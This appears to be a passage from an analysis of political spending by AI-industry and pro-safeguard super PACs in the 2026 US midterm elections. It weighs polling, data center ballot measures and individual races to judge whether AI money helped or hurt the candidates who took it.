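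The candidates Guardrails Alliance backed in safe seats won, as expected. The money may still have been useful, because members of Congress from safe districts serve for many years, often chair committees, and may be grateful for support they did not need. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI groups mostly support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win, and that much of the spending is meant more to send politicians a signal than to change results.

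The industry started losing before the national swing took shape. In March, AI and cryptocurrency groups "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). Those defeats came in Democratic primaries, so Republicans' unpopularity could not have caused them.

By late October, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis of FEC records. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout." Leading the Future may also have avoided close races because it wanted to work with whichever party won. Either reason would explain its caution without Guardrails Alliance having had much to do with it.

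### Whether AI itself cost candidates votes

Guardrails Alliance wants AI money to become a liability for anyone who accepts it. That could be happening even if the group's ads had no effect, because voters may have formed a low opinion of the industry on their own. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Across ten states, voters sided against data centers on 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concludes that opposition to data centers helped shape key races.

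However, when Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues earlier in the year, AI ranked 29th, although it had gained more in importance than any other issue. This is compatible with the exit poll, because people will readily agree that something is a major factor when a pollster asks about it directly, but still put the cost of living first when they have to choose. The exit poll's question also combined AI with data centers, which affect people's electricity bills and neighborhoods.

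The ballot measures are better evidence than either poll because people were voting only on data centers. They show that local construction is unpopular, but not that voters in Montana or North Carolina knew which super PAC had paid for a candidate's ads or punished the candidate for it.

The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop his bill on AI transparency. He refused, attacked AI super PAC money during his campaign and won his June race for the state Senate. The Democratic swing can't explain his win. Axios took results like this as a sign that challenging the industry was not politically toxic. One state race is weak evidence for a national claim, but it does suggest that a Republican can defy the industry and still win.

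Both sides described the November results as a reason to continue. Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," and Carson said, "We showed our might." He said little about the four Republicans his network had backed who lost. Leading the Future said it was committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares." Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

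The safety side also spent more. Gage attributes $44.4 million to super PACs that favor safeguards and $27.9 million to their opponents, using Transformer's data from early November. Citation Needed's later figure for Leading the Future, $37.6 million, narrows the gap but does not close it. Bores lost despite the safety side's larger total, so political money alone may not explain the defeats of Flint and Buckhout.
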